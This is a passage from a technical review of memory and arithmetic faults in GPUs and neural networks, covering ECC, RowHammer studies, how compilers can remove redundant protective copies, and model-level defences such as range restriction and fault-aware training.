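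Cui and colleagues blame the failed remappings on a shortage of spare rows, because the H100 has 512, the same as the A100, despite its larger memory. But the H100s had only 24 errors in total, too few to use up 512 spares on any one GPU unless testing before the measurement period had already used most of them. A shortage in one part of the memory seems more likely, since Lin and colleagues note that a GPU also reports failure after nine uncorrectable errors in a single bank, a subdivision of the memory.

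An uncorrectable memory error can leave a GPU usable, but every job on Delta that encountered one failed, whether or not the driver contained the error. In one case, two bits flipped on an H100 at 2:08 in the morning, and the job died 11 seconds later. The node accepted no new work until 21:39, more than 19 hours after the flip. Much of the delay in such cases comes from draining the node, which means that operators stop giving it new jobs and wait for the running ones to finish before they restart it. The 19-hour recovery was unusually slow, as the average was 2.2 hours for H100 nodes and 0.88 hours for A100 nodes. A later failure kept the same node out of service for only two minutes.

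These interruptions add up in large jobs. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training run on 608 H100s and found that the operator would need 31 spare GPUs, or 5%, to keep the job available 99.9% of the time. Cutting each recovery to five minutes would reduce the spares needed to 2%.

The Delta study concludes that recovery in the application is largely ineffective and that the memory and the hardware have to improve. Recovery here means handling the error message or restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state. For instance, some machine-learning libraries can skip a training step after an illegal memory access, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. The study did not measure whether a network could tolerate wrong weights, so it does not show that protecting the model itself would be ineffective.

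The driver terminates the program when it detects an uncorrectable error, even if the flipped bits were in the low-order digits of an unimportant weight. A network's own tolerance therefore helps only with silent errors, which the hardware misses and logs like Delta's never record. The study makes a good case for better hardware to handle detected errors, but it provides no evidence about silent ones.

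### The same GPU in three supercomputers

Zhu and colleagues compared Delta with two other machines, Polaris and Perlmutter. The logs cover 67.77 million GPU-hours on 10,693 GPUs, all A100s except for 400 A40s in Delta. They reported over 2,500 times as many double-bit errors per GPU per day on Polaris as on Delta.

Of the 39,837 double-bit errors on Polaris, 39,144 occurred on a single day. A program crashes only once no matter how many bad words the GPU reports, so the number of separate events is a better guide to the harm than the total number of errors.

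| | Delta | Polaris | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 849 | 2,240 | 7,604 |
| GPU-hours | 7.32 million | 14.66 million | 45.79 million |
| Double-bit errors | 9 | 39,837 | 17,926 |
| Events | 2 | 44 | 77 |
| Events per million GPU-hours | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Counted by event, the gap between Delta and Polaris shrinks to about elevenfold, and Delta's rate is based on two events. That is still a large gap for machines with much the same GPU. Delta's A100s were unusually reliable, so the H100s beside them look worse than they would against the A100s of Polaris or Perlmutter. Even so, the H100s had 17 double-bit errors, or eight per million GPU-hours, which is a higher rate than that of any of the three machines in the table, although the two teams grouped their errors slightly differently.

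In 326 days of records, ECC corrected about seven million single-bit errors on Perlmutter's GPUs. These errors occurred on 344 GPUs, or one in 22. Without ECC, each of those GPUs would have held at least one wrong bit without reporting it.

Corrected single-bit errors can also be a warning of double-bit errors. On Perlmutter, 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, often on the same day. But a list of GPUs with past errors would not help an operator much, because most affected GPUs had errors for only one to three weeks. Temperature, power draw and utilisation were also poor predictors, with no correlation above 0.32.

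### Workstations, game consoles' cousins and edge devices

Workstation and consumer graphics cards mostly use GDDR, a cheaper type of memory than HBM. On workstation cards such as the A6000, ECC is optional. Its check bits are stored in ordinary memory, so turning ECC on leaves less room for data and adds memory traffic. For this reason, it tends to be left off. *GPUBreach* (2026), a security paper, reports that two cloud providers rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Lin and colleagues used an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 in the cloud, and the provider gave them no way to turn ECC on.

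ECC support is harder to determine for consumer cards. NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC applies to workstation and data-centre GPUs and to Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other embedded uses, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD's security notice *GPUHammer* (2025) confirms that the company supports an ECC feature for GDDR6 memory. It lists products that use GDDR6, including many gaming cards, but does not state which of them offer ECC. Buyers have to check each card's specification.

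CPUs show a similar divide. Servers normally use memory with ECC, while most laptops and desktop computers do not.

In edge devices, whether the memory is protected often depends on the company that built the board. A small accelerator usually keeps its weights in memory that it shares with the rest of the device, and the accelerator's supplier may not control whether that memory has ECC. The board that Memon and colleagues irradiated, the one that classified everything as a bird, had no ECC on its external memory. A data-centre GPU would have corrected a single bit flip in a stored weight or stopped the program after a double flip, but this board could do neither and continued to output classifications.

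### What the owner can still set

ECC is the most important setting on a fixed chip, and a security flaw brought it to wide attention in 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, showed that the RowHammer weakness also affects GPUs. The researchers flipped bits in the memory of an A6000 and damaged the weights of neural networks stored there. Accuracy fell from 80% (The Hacker News, 2025), and the University of Toronto called the effects catastrophic.

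The Hacker News reported that NVIDIA responded by urging customers to enable ECC. This takes one command and a restart. The researchers had seen only single-bit flips, which ECC can correct.

Error-correcting code (ECC) moderately reduces speed and usable memory. *GPUHammer* reports that machine-learning programs ran 3% to 10% slower and memory bandwidth fell by up to 12%. The paper gives the loss of memory capacity as 6.5%, while the project's website gives 6.25%. The lower figure matches the layout that Lin and colleagues describe, with two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, and amounts to 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB.

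A year later, ECC no longer looked sufficient against a deliberate attacker. Lin and colleagues produced thousands of times as many flips as GPUHammer on four models of Ampere workstation card. With so many flips, some fell in the same word. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the GPU until it was reset. A few words had three flips, enough to get past SECDED unnoticed. They also gained full control of the computer despite ECC.

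NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, NVIDIA advises owners to keep ECC on, but also to restrict which parts of the host computer's memory the GPU can reach, watch the error counters, and review who shares the GPU. For work that needs more assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products. A new driver alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

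The evidence for the data-centre products is encouraging but limited. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, and *GPUBreach* reports no known successful RowHammer attack on a GPU with HBM as of May 2026. However, researchers have made few attempts, and the number of flips on GDDR cards also looked small until someone tried harder.

ECC is still as useful against ordinary faults, which are not deliberately directed at the same word. The owner of a fixed chip can also respond to those faults in other ways. Cui and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud division recommends switching off the GSP, which gives up some performance for stability. An operator can also keep spare machines ready and reset a GPU soon after an uncorrectable error so that the row remapping takes effect. No documented setting makes a GPU check its own multiplications.

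### Weights that someone has rewritten

In October 2026, CNN reported that Eclypsium, a security company, had demonstrated an attack with subtler effects than a ruined classifier (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA system. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The company says that the attack takes under a minute, that users would notice nothing, and that other makers' hardware is open to the same kind of attack.

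Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access controls block them.

NVIDIA's reply concerns access to memory rather than ECC. ECC checks that memory returns what was last written to it, so it cannot detect an intruder overwriting a weight through an ordinary write. The memory controller computes new check bits for the new value, and every later read passes the check.

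## Why protect the model rather than the chip?

The owner of a fixed chip cannot add circuits to it, but can often change the network that runs on it. Ahmadilivani and colleagues build their case for model-level protection on this. They deal with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small blocks of weights (filters) across an image. Each filter produces one grid of activations, or channel. Their argument has five premises:

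1. Many users cannot alter their hardware, whether it is a CPU, a GPU, another off-the-shelf chip, or a hard or firm core.
2. Selective hardening, which runs the most sensitive neurons on specially protected circuits, needs an FPGA or a custom chip that the user can redesign.
3. Pruning around faulty processing elements, which removes the weights that would land on them, has to start afresh for every chip.
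4. Quantization, which limits the range of a network's numbers and so the damage from a flipped bit, needs dedicated hardware.
5. Error-correcting codes and algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which checks a matrix calculation with sums that must agree, cost too much memory and computation.

They conclude that protection in the model "provides more flexibility without sacrificing generality", but they do not define generality.

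### Do the premises hold?

The argument that users cannot alter the hardware holds for finished processors, but buyers of cores have some options, such as tripled flip-flops in a firm core. Some accelerator designs are also open source, including NEureka, which Tedeschi and colleagues turned into Safe-NEureka. But an open design is useful only to someone who can have a chip made.

A chip that the user cannot change may still have its own protection. Ahmadilivani and colleagues simulated uncorrected bit flips, which are realistic for a card without ECC. On an A100, ECC would repair a single flip before the network used the weight, so model-level protection would add less.

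Selective hardening requires a modifiable chip only if it relies on special circuits. Software can get a similar effect by repeating the sensitive operations on ordinary circuits. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Winograd Convolution*. They measure how much accuracy recovers when one layer is free of faults, triplicate some of the operations in the most sensitive layer, and continue until the network is accurate enough. They start with multiplications, because errors there do more harm than errors in additions, and otherwise choose operations at random so that the scheme suits many types of chip. Ahmadilivani and colleagues also use software, but duplicate only the most vulnerable channels.

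Pruning around faulty elements is a form of model-level protection, because it changes the network's weights, but it depends on the chip, because each chip has its own pattern of faults. Changing the model instead of the chip is therefore not enough to make a method hardware-agnostic. Ahmadilivani and colleagues overstate the limits of such methods when they add that they work only for faults already diagnosed in the laboratory, since Liu and colleagues list several that retrain a network after detecting faults in operation. But retraining takes time and data, which a car on the road is unlikely to have.

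The premise about quantization was already too broad in 2024. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, TensorRT, the company's software for preparing and running networks on its GPUs, can run layers in 8-bit integers. It runs them on Tensor Cores, the GPU's units for matrix arithmetic. The RTX 3090 that Ahmadilivani and colleagues used in their experiments has Tensor Cores that support 8-bit integers. Quantization does not remove the problem entirely, because some layers lose too much accuracy as integers and have to stay in floating point, where a flip in the highest exponent bit is just as harmful as before. Ahmadilivani and colleagues accept that users can combine quantization with other model-level methods.

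Error-correcting codes (ECC) add modest overhead when the memory controller does the encoding. GPUHammer reports that ECC slows an A6000 by 3% to 10%, while Ahmadilivani and colleagues report that their method adds 12% to running time when it duplicates 15% of the channels. The tests used different cards and networks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to leave ECC off. Overhead is a stronger objection to codes that software has to encode and decode. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes lightweight versions of ABFT, including one that computes the expected sum of a convolution from border pixels alone.

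The main reason to protect the model is therefore that many users cannot change their chips. This is a good reason, but it does not show that protecting the model is as general as protecting the chip.

### General across chips, networks or faults?

The claim about generality is most convincing if it means generality across chips. Ahmadilivani and colleagues wrote their protection in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and it assumes nothing about the underlying circuits, so in principle it can run wherever PyTorch runs. However, they tested it on only one model of GPU, so their experiments don't show that it works across chips.

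The same protected network may also tolerate faults better on some chips than on others, because software libraries compute convolutions in different ways. Xue and colleagues compared the standard method with Winograd convolution, which uses fewer multiplications and more additions. Without faults, both give the same answer. When they flipped bits in the results of individual multiplications and additions, accuracy was up to 35% higher with Winograd, but they saw no difference when they flipped bits in neurons. A new version of a library could therefore change how well a network withstands faults, and a test that corrupts only neurons would not reveal that change.

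It is harder to show that model-level protection works across different networks. Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested three image classifiers from two families, all on small images. Each new network needs its own analysis of vulnerable channels and its own record of normal activation ranges. Networks without channels need a different approach. In the doctoral thesis *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, Ahmadilivani (2025) protects LSTMs, which process sequences step by step, by checking and correcting weights during operation and clipping weights and activations.

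Results from one network are also a poor guide to another. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulated faults in the registers of an accelerator. A critical fault was a tenth as likely in LeNet, a small CNN, as in a simple three-layer network trained on the same handwritten digits. The chance rose more than tenfold when LeNet was trained on CIFAR-10 pictures instead. The researchers attribute the increase to that version's lower accuracy, 70.8% compared with 98.6% on digits.

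Hardware that checks the arithmetic does not need a separate analysis for each network. Wiese and colleagues chose to protect a matrix multiplication engine partly because it supports more kinds of operations than earlier accelerators with selective triplication, which mostly ran CNNs.

Of the reasons to protect the model, the claim that it guards against many kinds of fault has the least support. Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped bits only in stored parameters, including those of the protective layers they had added. They did not corrupt activations, arithmetic or control logic. Duplicate channels might catch a brief arithmetic error that affects only one copy. But if an activation is already wrong when it enters the layer, both copies use it and produce the same wrong result. A permanently faulty multiplier may also corrupt both copies in the same way. If a fault in the control logic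 freezes the program, the checks inside the network never run.

### The case for protection at lower levels

Liu and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that protection at lower levels gives better guarantees because it handles more kinds of fault. The reasoning is sound, since a circuit that compares two products can catch an error in either one, whichever network is running. Individual hardware designs still have gaps, as HyCA does with transient faults.

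They also say model-level protection is not enough on its own, for several reasons. There are too many combinations of faults to consider when designing a model. In a grid of 1,024 processing elements, ten faulty ones can be arranged in about 3 × 10^23 ways. Most model-level methods also need lengthy training, which rules out quick recovery during operation, and the training data may not be available where the network runs. Finally, changing a network in a safety-critical system may require a new and expensive safety evaluation.

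These objections apply mainly to methods that retrain. The basic method of Ahmadilivani and colleagues works on a finished network and corrects errors as they occur, even when their locations are not known in advance. It still needs data and changes a network that someone may already have certified.

Because of the cost, Liu and colleagues do not recommend relying on hardware alone either, and favour combining levels of protection. Xue and colleagues similarly consider it more flexible and cheaper to use a network's own fault tolerance, at least to reduce the other protection it needs. But they warn that some methods need retraining for each fault scenario, and that others add computation or "compromise the model generality".

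Much of the disagreement comes from having different users in mind. The survey compares levels of protection as if the engineer could choose any of them. A chip designer can, and has good reason to start with the hardware, but someone who has bought a GPU can add protection only in software. For that buyer, a partial guarantee may well be worth having.

### Access to the model and its data

Ahmadilivani and colleagues object to fault-aware training, which exposes a network to simulated faults while it learns, partly because it requires access to the parameters. Their own method also requires this access, because it measures how strongly each weight affects the output scores. It then copies the filters in the most vulnerable channels and inserts a correction layer after every layer that has weights, so the user must also be able to edit the network's structure. If a camera comes with a compiled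 network inside, or a company offers its model only through a web service, only the supplier can add this protection.

The method also runs the training data through the network to record the normal range of each channel. Neither this step nor the vulnerability formula, which compares each score with the network's own top score, needs labels, so a representative set of unlabelled inputs might be enough. If the inputs in use are more varied than the recorded ones, the protection may treat healthy activations as errors. Making a smaller, pruned version of the network requires labelled data for ten further rounds of training.

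The device must also support the operations that the protection uses, such as comparing two values or detecting NaN. TensorRT lets developers add missing operations as plugins, but they must write them in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, so the plugins do not run on other makers' chips. On a small accelerator with a fixed list of operations, an unsupported check may have to run on a separate CPU, and moving activations to the CPU and back after every layer could take far longer than the check itself.

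### How a compiler can remove the spare copy

Before a network runs on a device, a compiler usually rewrites it to make it faster. The compiler treats the network as a graph of operations and constants, which include the weights. One common step, common-subexpression elimination, looks for operations of the same type with the same inputs. Their results should be equal, so the compiler keeps only one of them. This step assumes that the hardware makes no errors, so it also removes spare copies that were added deliberately to protect against them.

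A neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.25 and inputs 1 and 4 outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. A developer could store a second copy of the weights, compute the output from each copy, and add a check that follows the rules of Ahmadilivani and colleagues. If the two outputs differ but both are in the normal range, here 0 to 4, the check passes on the smaller. If only one is in range, it passes on that one, and if neither is, it passes on zero.

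A compiler could then make the following changes:

1. It finds two sets of weights with identical values and stores them once.
2. It finds two calculations with the same weights and inputs and keeps one.
3. It sends the single result to both inputs of the check, which now always finds that they agree.

| What happens to one stored 0.5 | Output with separate copies | Output after merging |
|---|---|---|
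| It stays correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A flip turns it into 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| A flip turns it into 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.5 | 0 |

After merging, the range limit still stops the enormous value, but nothing corrects it, and the smaller error goes undetected. Testing accuracy on fault-free hardware would not reveal the problem, because the two versions behave identically until a fault occurs.

### Which software merges copies?

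ONNX is a common file format for exchanging networks, and ONNX Runtime runs them on many types of chip. Its documentation describes optimisations that remove "redundant computation" and are on by default. The published list does not mention common-subexpression elimination, but the program includes it. The source-code change *Eliminate redundant subexpressions* describes merging operations that "will always evaluate to the same value". *Address string attribute issue* shows that ONNX Runtime's developers were still maintaining this step in May 2026.

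Another change record, ONNX Runtime's *Share more constant initializers*, describes a case much like the worked example. Two identical operations received the same data, but each had its own copy of a constant. The compiler kept both operations because it treated the copies as different constants. The developers considered this a missed opportunity and extended the step that merges constants so that the compiler could remove the repeated operation.

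Large filters are less likely to be merged than small constants. ONNX Runtime's *Address performance regression with duplicate initializers across DML partitions* describes the merging step as meant for small arrays. In ONNX's separate toolkit for editing networks, common-subexpression elimination merges constants of up to ten numbers by default. The two weights in the example fall below that limit, while a 3 × 3 filter over 64 input channels has 576 weights. But the toolkit also has a step that removes duplicate weight arrays, with an adjustable size limit. If a developer runs that step first, two calculations with large filters can end up sharing one array, and the compiler can then merge the calculations.

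When PyTorch exports a network to ONNX, it can also merge weights that occupy the same place in memory, according to PyTorch's *[ONNX] De-duplicate initializers*. The export therefore keeps a second copy that has its own memory, but merges two names for the same array into one.

XLA, a machine-learning compiler that Google developed, can go further. The *xla::HloCSE Class Reference*, which documents an old version, describes merging identical constants and identical instructions and mentions no size limit. A blog post, *xla compiler pipeline* (2026), still lists common-subexpression elimination among the steps that XLA applies for every type of hardware. OpenXLA's *HLO Passes* puts the number of such steps at several hundred and describes only a few.

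The evidence for TensorRT is more reassuring. NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* lists no step that merges identical constants. A user in the forum thread *When does horizontal fusion happen for TensorRT's graph optimization?* reports that TensorRT combined the first layers of two identical networks when they shared an input. Combining two layers into one kernel does not necessarily discard either set of weights, so the report does not show that TensorRT removes spare copies.

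LiteRT, Google's software for running networks on phones and embedded devices, has a converter that uses the MLIR compiler framework. LLVM's *CSE.cpp* provides common-subexpression elimination for MLIR, but LiteRT may not apply it in every conversion, so a developer would need to inspect the converted network to check.

Constant folding, which both ONNX Runtime and XLA perform, is a separate danger. It computes in advance any part of the network that depends only on constants. Suppose a developer adds a checksum of the weights to the network to detect bit flips during operation. Because the checksum depends only on constants, the compiler may compute it once, while the weights are still intact, and store the result. The check would then pass even if the weights later changed.

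Developers can reduce these risks by adding copies as extra filters in an existing layer, which suits channel duplication. These copies should survive because none of the merging steps described above compares individual filters inside a single array. Weights that the network receives as inputs are also safer than constants, because their values are not fixed when the network is compiled. For example, the ONNX step that removes duplicate arrays skips such weights. ONNX Runtime also lets users turn optimisation off, which makes the network somewhat slower, or save the optimised network and inspect it.

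Inspecting the optimised network is better than relying on the documentation, because ONNX Runtime has an extra level of optimisation that its public guide does not describe. The user also has to repeat the inspection for each type of chip, since the optimised network can differ. A protected model may therefore be hardware-agnostic in PyTorch but not once it is deployed on the device.

### Checks and fused kernels

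Compilers also fuse neighbouring operations, which means combining them into one kernel. TensorRT, for instance, can fuse a convolution with the ReLU that follows it. This avoids writing the intermediate result to external memory and reading it back, and it saves the 5 to 15 microseconds typically needed to start another kernel. But the convolution's output before ReLU is never stored in memory as a complete array, so a separate checking program cannot read it.

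A check that is part of the network is safer, because fusion has to preserve the network's behaviour. Its overhead depends on how well it fits the patterns that the compiler can fuse. Limiting activations to a range fits well, since TensorRT can fuse a convolution with a clipping operation. Comparing two copies is more complicated and may need a separate kernel. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so one extra kernel after each would add 80 to 240 microseconds of launch time per inference. CUDA Graphs can avoid most of this by recording a sequence of kernels and launching them together.

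TensorRT fuses operations automatically when it builds a network, and its build log lists the combined layers under names such as "ip1 + relu1". A developer can test whether the protection still works by corrupting one copy of a weight in the compiled network and checking that the output is still correct.

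## How can a network be made to tolerate wrong values?

The most damaging bit flips turn a small weight into an enormous one, which usually produces an enormous activation. Without faults, activations stay within a much narrower range, so range restriction treats unusually large ones as errors. A developer runs the finished network on clean data and stores the largest value each layer produces as that layer's bound. In operation, the network replaces any activation that exceeds its bound.

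Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, replace an excessive value with the bound itself. Their method, Ranger, computes

f(x) = min(max(x, low), high)

where low and high are the smallest and largest values recorded for the layer. They use a random 20% of the training data for the recording. For VGG16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took about an hour, and only five of 50,000 unseen images later produced a healthy value above a bound.

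Bounding only the activation functions can let through large errors from the layers between them. For example, if one activation function has a bound of 10 and the next has a bound of 1,000, a fault in the pooling layer between them could turn 2 into 1,026, which the next bound would reduce only to 1,000. Pooling selects or averages values that are at most 10, so Ranger gives the pooling layer a bound of 10 as well.

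Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, set excessive values to zero instead:

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

Lowering the threshold T catches more errors, but setting it too low also removes healthy values. The search for a better T starts at the layer's observed maximum. It divides the interval from 0 to that maximum into three parts, simulates faults with T at each of the four boundaries, and continues in the part around the best result.

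One threshold for a whole layer is too loose for neurons whose healthy values are small. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, therefore give each neuron i its own bound λ_i. A sharp cut-off has no useful gradient for training the bound, so they use a smooth one, which is equivalent to

f(x) = max(0, x / (1 + e^(s(x − λ_i))))

with s positive. (The formula printed in the paper gives this result only if its coefficient k is negative.) Well below λ_i the denominator is close to 1 and x passes unchanged, while well above it the output falls towards zero. Each λ_i starts at the neuron's maximum on the training data. A short extra round of training then freezes the weights and adjusts only the bounds, using the loss

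L = L_task + (ζ/N) · Σ λ_i²

L_task penalises wrong answers, N is the number of neurons, and ζ sets how strongly the second term pushes the bounds down.

### What a bound catches

Take a tiny network in which neuron a has weights 0.5 and 0.25 and inputs 1 and 3, so that it outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.25. Neuron b outputs 3, and neither neuron exceeded 4 on clean data. The last layer computes two scores:

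- cat = 0.5a + b = 3.625
- dog = 1.5a = 1.875

The correct answer is "cat".

| Fault | No protection | Clip to 4 | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cat | cat | cat |
| The weight 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10^38, and so does a | dog | dog | cat |
| b becomes 10^38 | cat | cat | dog |
| The weight 0.25 becomes 1, and a becomes 3.5 | dog | dog | dog |

Clipping and zeroing both detect the two huge values. Clipping still gives the wrong answer when a is huge, because 4 is enough to favour "dog". Zeroing gives the wrong answer when b is huge, because it removes the evidence for "cat". Neither method detects the value 3.5, which is wrong but within the normal range.

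In a real layer with thousands of neurons, a single activation at its bound seldom decides the answer. Bounds therefore suit the faults in Ranger's tests, where Chen and colleagues flipped one bit per run in the result of an operation and assumed that ECC protects memory. Bounding activations cut the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44% across six classifiers. The tests used ten images per network, all correctly classified without faults, and excluded the final layer, where bounds do not help.

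Networks that output a number tolerate less error. Ranger cut the share of harmful faults from 24.98% to 0.49% in Comma.ai's steering network, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in NVIDIA's Dave steering network. A tighter bound can help, with some loss of accuracy. In a retrained version of Dave, a bound that cut off the top 0.1% of fault-free values reduced the share of faults causing steering errors of more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the average steering error without faults from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

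Ranger added 0.53% to the arithmetic on average and 2.4% to the running time on GPUs.

A wrong weight does more damage than a single wrong activation, because a convolution uses each weight at every position in the image. Clipping can then leave much of a channel at the upper bound, while zeroing removes the affected values. Hoang and colleagues tested their thresholds with bit errors in stored weights. At a bit error rate of 5 × 10^-7, AlexNet's accuracy averaged 69.36% with the thresholds and 51.16% without them, compared with 72.8% without faults. The worst runs improved more than the average. At a rate of 5 × 10^-8, the unprotected network's accuracy fell to 13.66% in its worst run, while the protected network's stayed near 72.8%.

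Ghavami and colleagues compared the three methods on VGG16 with bit flips in weights, biases and the stored bounds. At a BER of 3 × 10^-6, accuracy fell from 93.57% to 90.28% with FitAct and to 61.63% with FT-ClipAct, while Ranger gave almost no protection. FT-ClipAct may have been at a disadvantage, since Ghavami and colleagues describe its bounds as observed maxima and do not mention its search for lower ones. Hoang and colleagues had reported an accuracy gain of about 69 percentage points with FT-ClipAct on their own VGG-16 at a higher BER, 10^-5. FitAct's individual bounds increase running time by up to 12% and memory use by up to 6%.

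A bound shared across channels is even looser in language models. In the small model OPT-125M, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) found one channel that reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay within ±0.2.

### Activation functions with built-in limits

Some activation functions need no recorded bound. The sigmoid, for example, always returns a value between 0 and 1. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compared several functions and found that ReLU, which has no upper limit, failed at lower error rates than the others. A step function, which can output only two values, withstood errors best because it hides small errors completely.

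Bounded activation functions do not always stop NaN. If the highest exponent bit of a weight between 1 and 2 flips, the exponent becomes all ones, which the floating-point format reserves for infinity and NaN. The sigmoid of NaN is also NaN. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that flips in this bit caused errors 35.45% of the time on average in a network with ReLU and 17.85% in one with sigmoids. In the sigmoid network, 14.48% of the parameters lay between 1 and 2, so NaN accounts for most of that network's errors. The FT-ClipAct formula would turn NaN into zero if the code follows it literally, because NaN fails every comparison. A clip built from minimum and maximum operations may pass NaN on, depending on the software library.

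LogClip, a later variant of range restriction, also shrinks errors within the permitted range. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) describes a version that replaces each positive activation x with log(1 + x) and sets results above 6 to zero. If an error changes an activation from 1 to 100, the result changes from 0.7 to 4.6. LogClip also changes correct values, so the network has to be trained with it. In tests on six networks that predict numbers, Ma and Bloom's simplified LogClip network had about 10% less excess error than an unprotected one. Excess error is the error above that of the best fault-free network, added up over a wide range of fault rates.

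### Training with faults

Range restriction leaves the weights as they are. Fault-aware training changes them so that the network depends less on any single value. Ordinary training adjusts the weights w to reduce a loss L, which compares the network's output f(x, w) with the correct answer y. A simple fault-aware version minimises

L(f(x, w), y) + λ · L(f(x, w̃), y)

where w̃ is a damaged copy of the weights and λ sets how much tolerance counts against ordinary accuracy. Each training step goes as follows:

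1. Take a batch of examples and run the undamaged network.
2. Flip random bits in a copy of the weights and run the same examples again.
3. Compute both losses and their gradients.
4. Update the undamaged weights, and draw new flips for the next batch.

A flipped bit changes a weight abruptly, so the gradient cannot pass through the flip in the usual way. The straight-through estimator, a common solution, treats the damage as a fixed amount added to the weight. The gradient then passes to the original weight as if no flip had occurred. Some methods damage activations instead of weights, or train on the damaged network's loss alone.

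*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that, with accuracy loss limited to 1%, fault-aware training let one network withstand over 50% more faults and another, MobileNetV2, three times as many. The training did not reduce either network's accuracy in the absence of faults. However, large errors in the 32-bit parts made training unstable, so the researchers injected no faults there and assumed that hardware would protect those parts.

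According to *ESupNNet* (2026), which proposes a separate network to detect errors, fault-aware training can reduce accuracy when no faults occur and takes a lot of energy for a large model. It also requires changing a network that is already validated.

### Does the tolerance carry over to other faults?

A network trained to tolerate missing weights can spread its evidence over many neurons, but this does not protect it from a weight of 10^38, which outweighs all the others combined. A network that tolerates scattered errors can also fail when the same number of errors fall in one channel. Random bit flips during training affect different weights in each batch, whereas a broken multiplier may affect the same few channels in every inference.

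Training a network on one kind of error can give it some tolerance to another. Ma and Bloom trained networks with blocks of zeroed inputs and weights and blocks of weights with reversed signs, then tested them with bursts of neighbouring bit flips in the weights. Training on the same kind of bursts changed the average result by only 3.3%. Every network in this comparison also had a repair mechanism, so the figure does not isolate the effect of training. The weights were also 8-bit integers, so bit flips could not make them enormous.

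### Searching for a more tolerant structure

FTT-NAS, which Liu and colleagues describe in a case study, searches for a network structure that tolerates faults well. It is a form of neural architecture search, in which a program tries many combinations of layers and connections. The search covers about 10^25 possible structures, too many to train one by one, so FTT-NAS trains a single large network that contains the parameters of all of them. A smaller network, the controller, picks a structure, tests it under simulated faults with the shared parameters, and uses the score to improve its next choice. The selected structure then goes through its own fault-aware training.

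The developers chose the simulated faults to match particular hardware. For FPGAs, they raised or lowered an activation by a power of two, as a flipped bit in an adder would. For resistive memory, an experimental type that stores weights as electrical resistance, they held weights at the largest or smallest value the format allows.

A network structure found with stuck weights beat the standard ResNet, VGG and MobileNet designs under that type of fault and two others, including random bit flips in the weight buffer. All three types affected weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well the structure tolerates errors in arithmetic.

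### Rescaling weights and limiting their range

Liu and colleagues also describe a way to make existing channels more equally sensitive. Christoph Schorn's group measures how sensitive each channel in a layer is, rescales the weights to even out the differences, and then fine-tunes the network, repeating both steps several times.

With ReLU, a channel can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Doubling the channel's incoming weights and bias doubles its activations, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Suppose an outgoing weight is 4. An error of 1 in the activation then changes the next layer's sum by 4, but after rescaling it changes the sum by only 2. But an error in the outgoing weight now changes the sum twice as much, because it multiplies an activation twice as large. Rescaling therefore reduces sensitivity to some errors while increasing sensitivity to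 others, and it helps only if the original balance was poor.

Quantization limits the size of errors more directly. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and a network that computes entirely in integers also clips each layer's output to the 8-bit range. The developer sets this range from sample inputs, much as Ranger sets its bounds. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Ranger's bounds were identical to the existing 8-bit range in 91% of the activation layers tested. Ranger also made almost no difference to Ma and Bloom's 8-bit networks. Adding Ranger to such a network therefore brings little benefit.

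Longer integer and fixed-point formats allow larger errors. Ghavami and colleagues used 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 bits before the binary point, so a wrong value could reach about 32,768. That is far above the normal range of an activation, but much smaller than the 10^38 possible in floating point.

Ma and Bloom attribute an average of 55.5% of the damage from single-bit flips in an 8-bit weight to the top bit, 31.6% to the next, and 12.8% to the other six together. But they cite an earlier study, PrioriFI, in which the more significant of two bits was often not the more harmful one, because later layers masked the larger error.

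Quantized networks usually still contain some 32-bit numbers. Each group of integer weights has a scale factor, which gives the size of one step:

real weight = integer × scale

If the scale is a floating-point number, a flip in its highest exponent bit can make every weight in the group enormous. Ma and Bloom assumed that the scales were protected. Protecting them need not add much overhead, since their largest network has about 70,000 parameters and only 529 scales.

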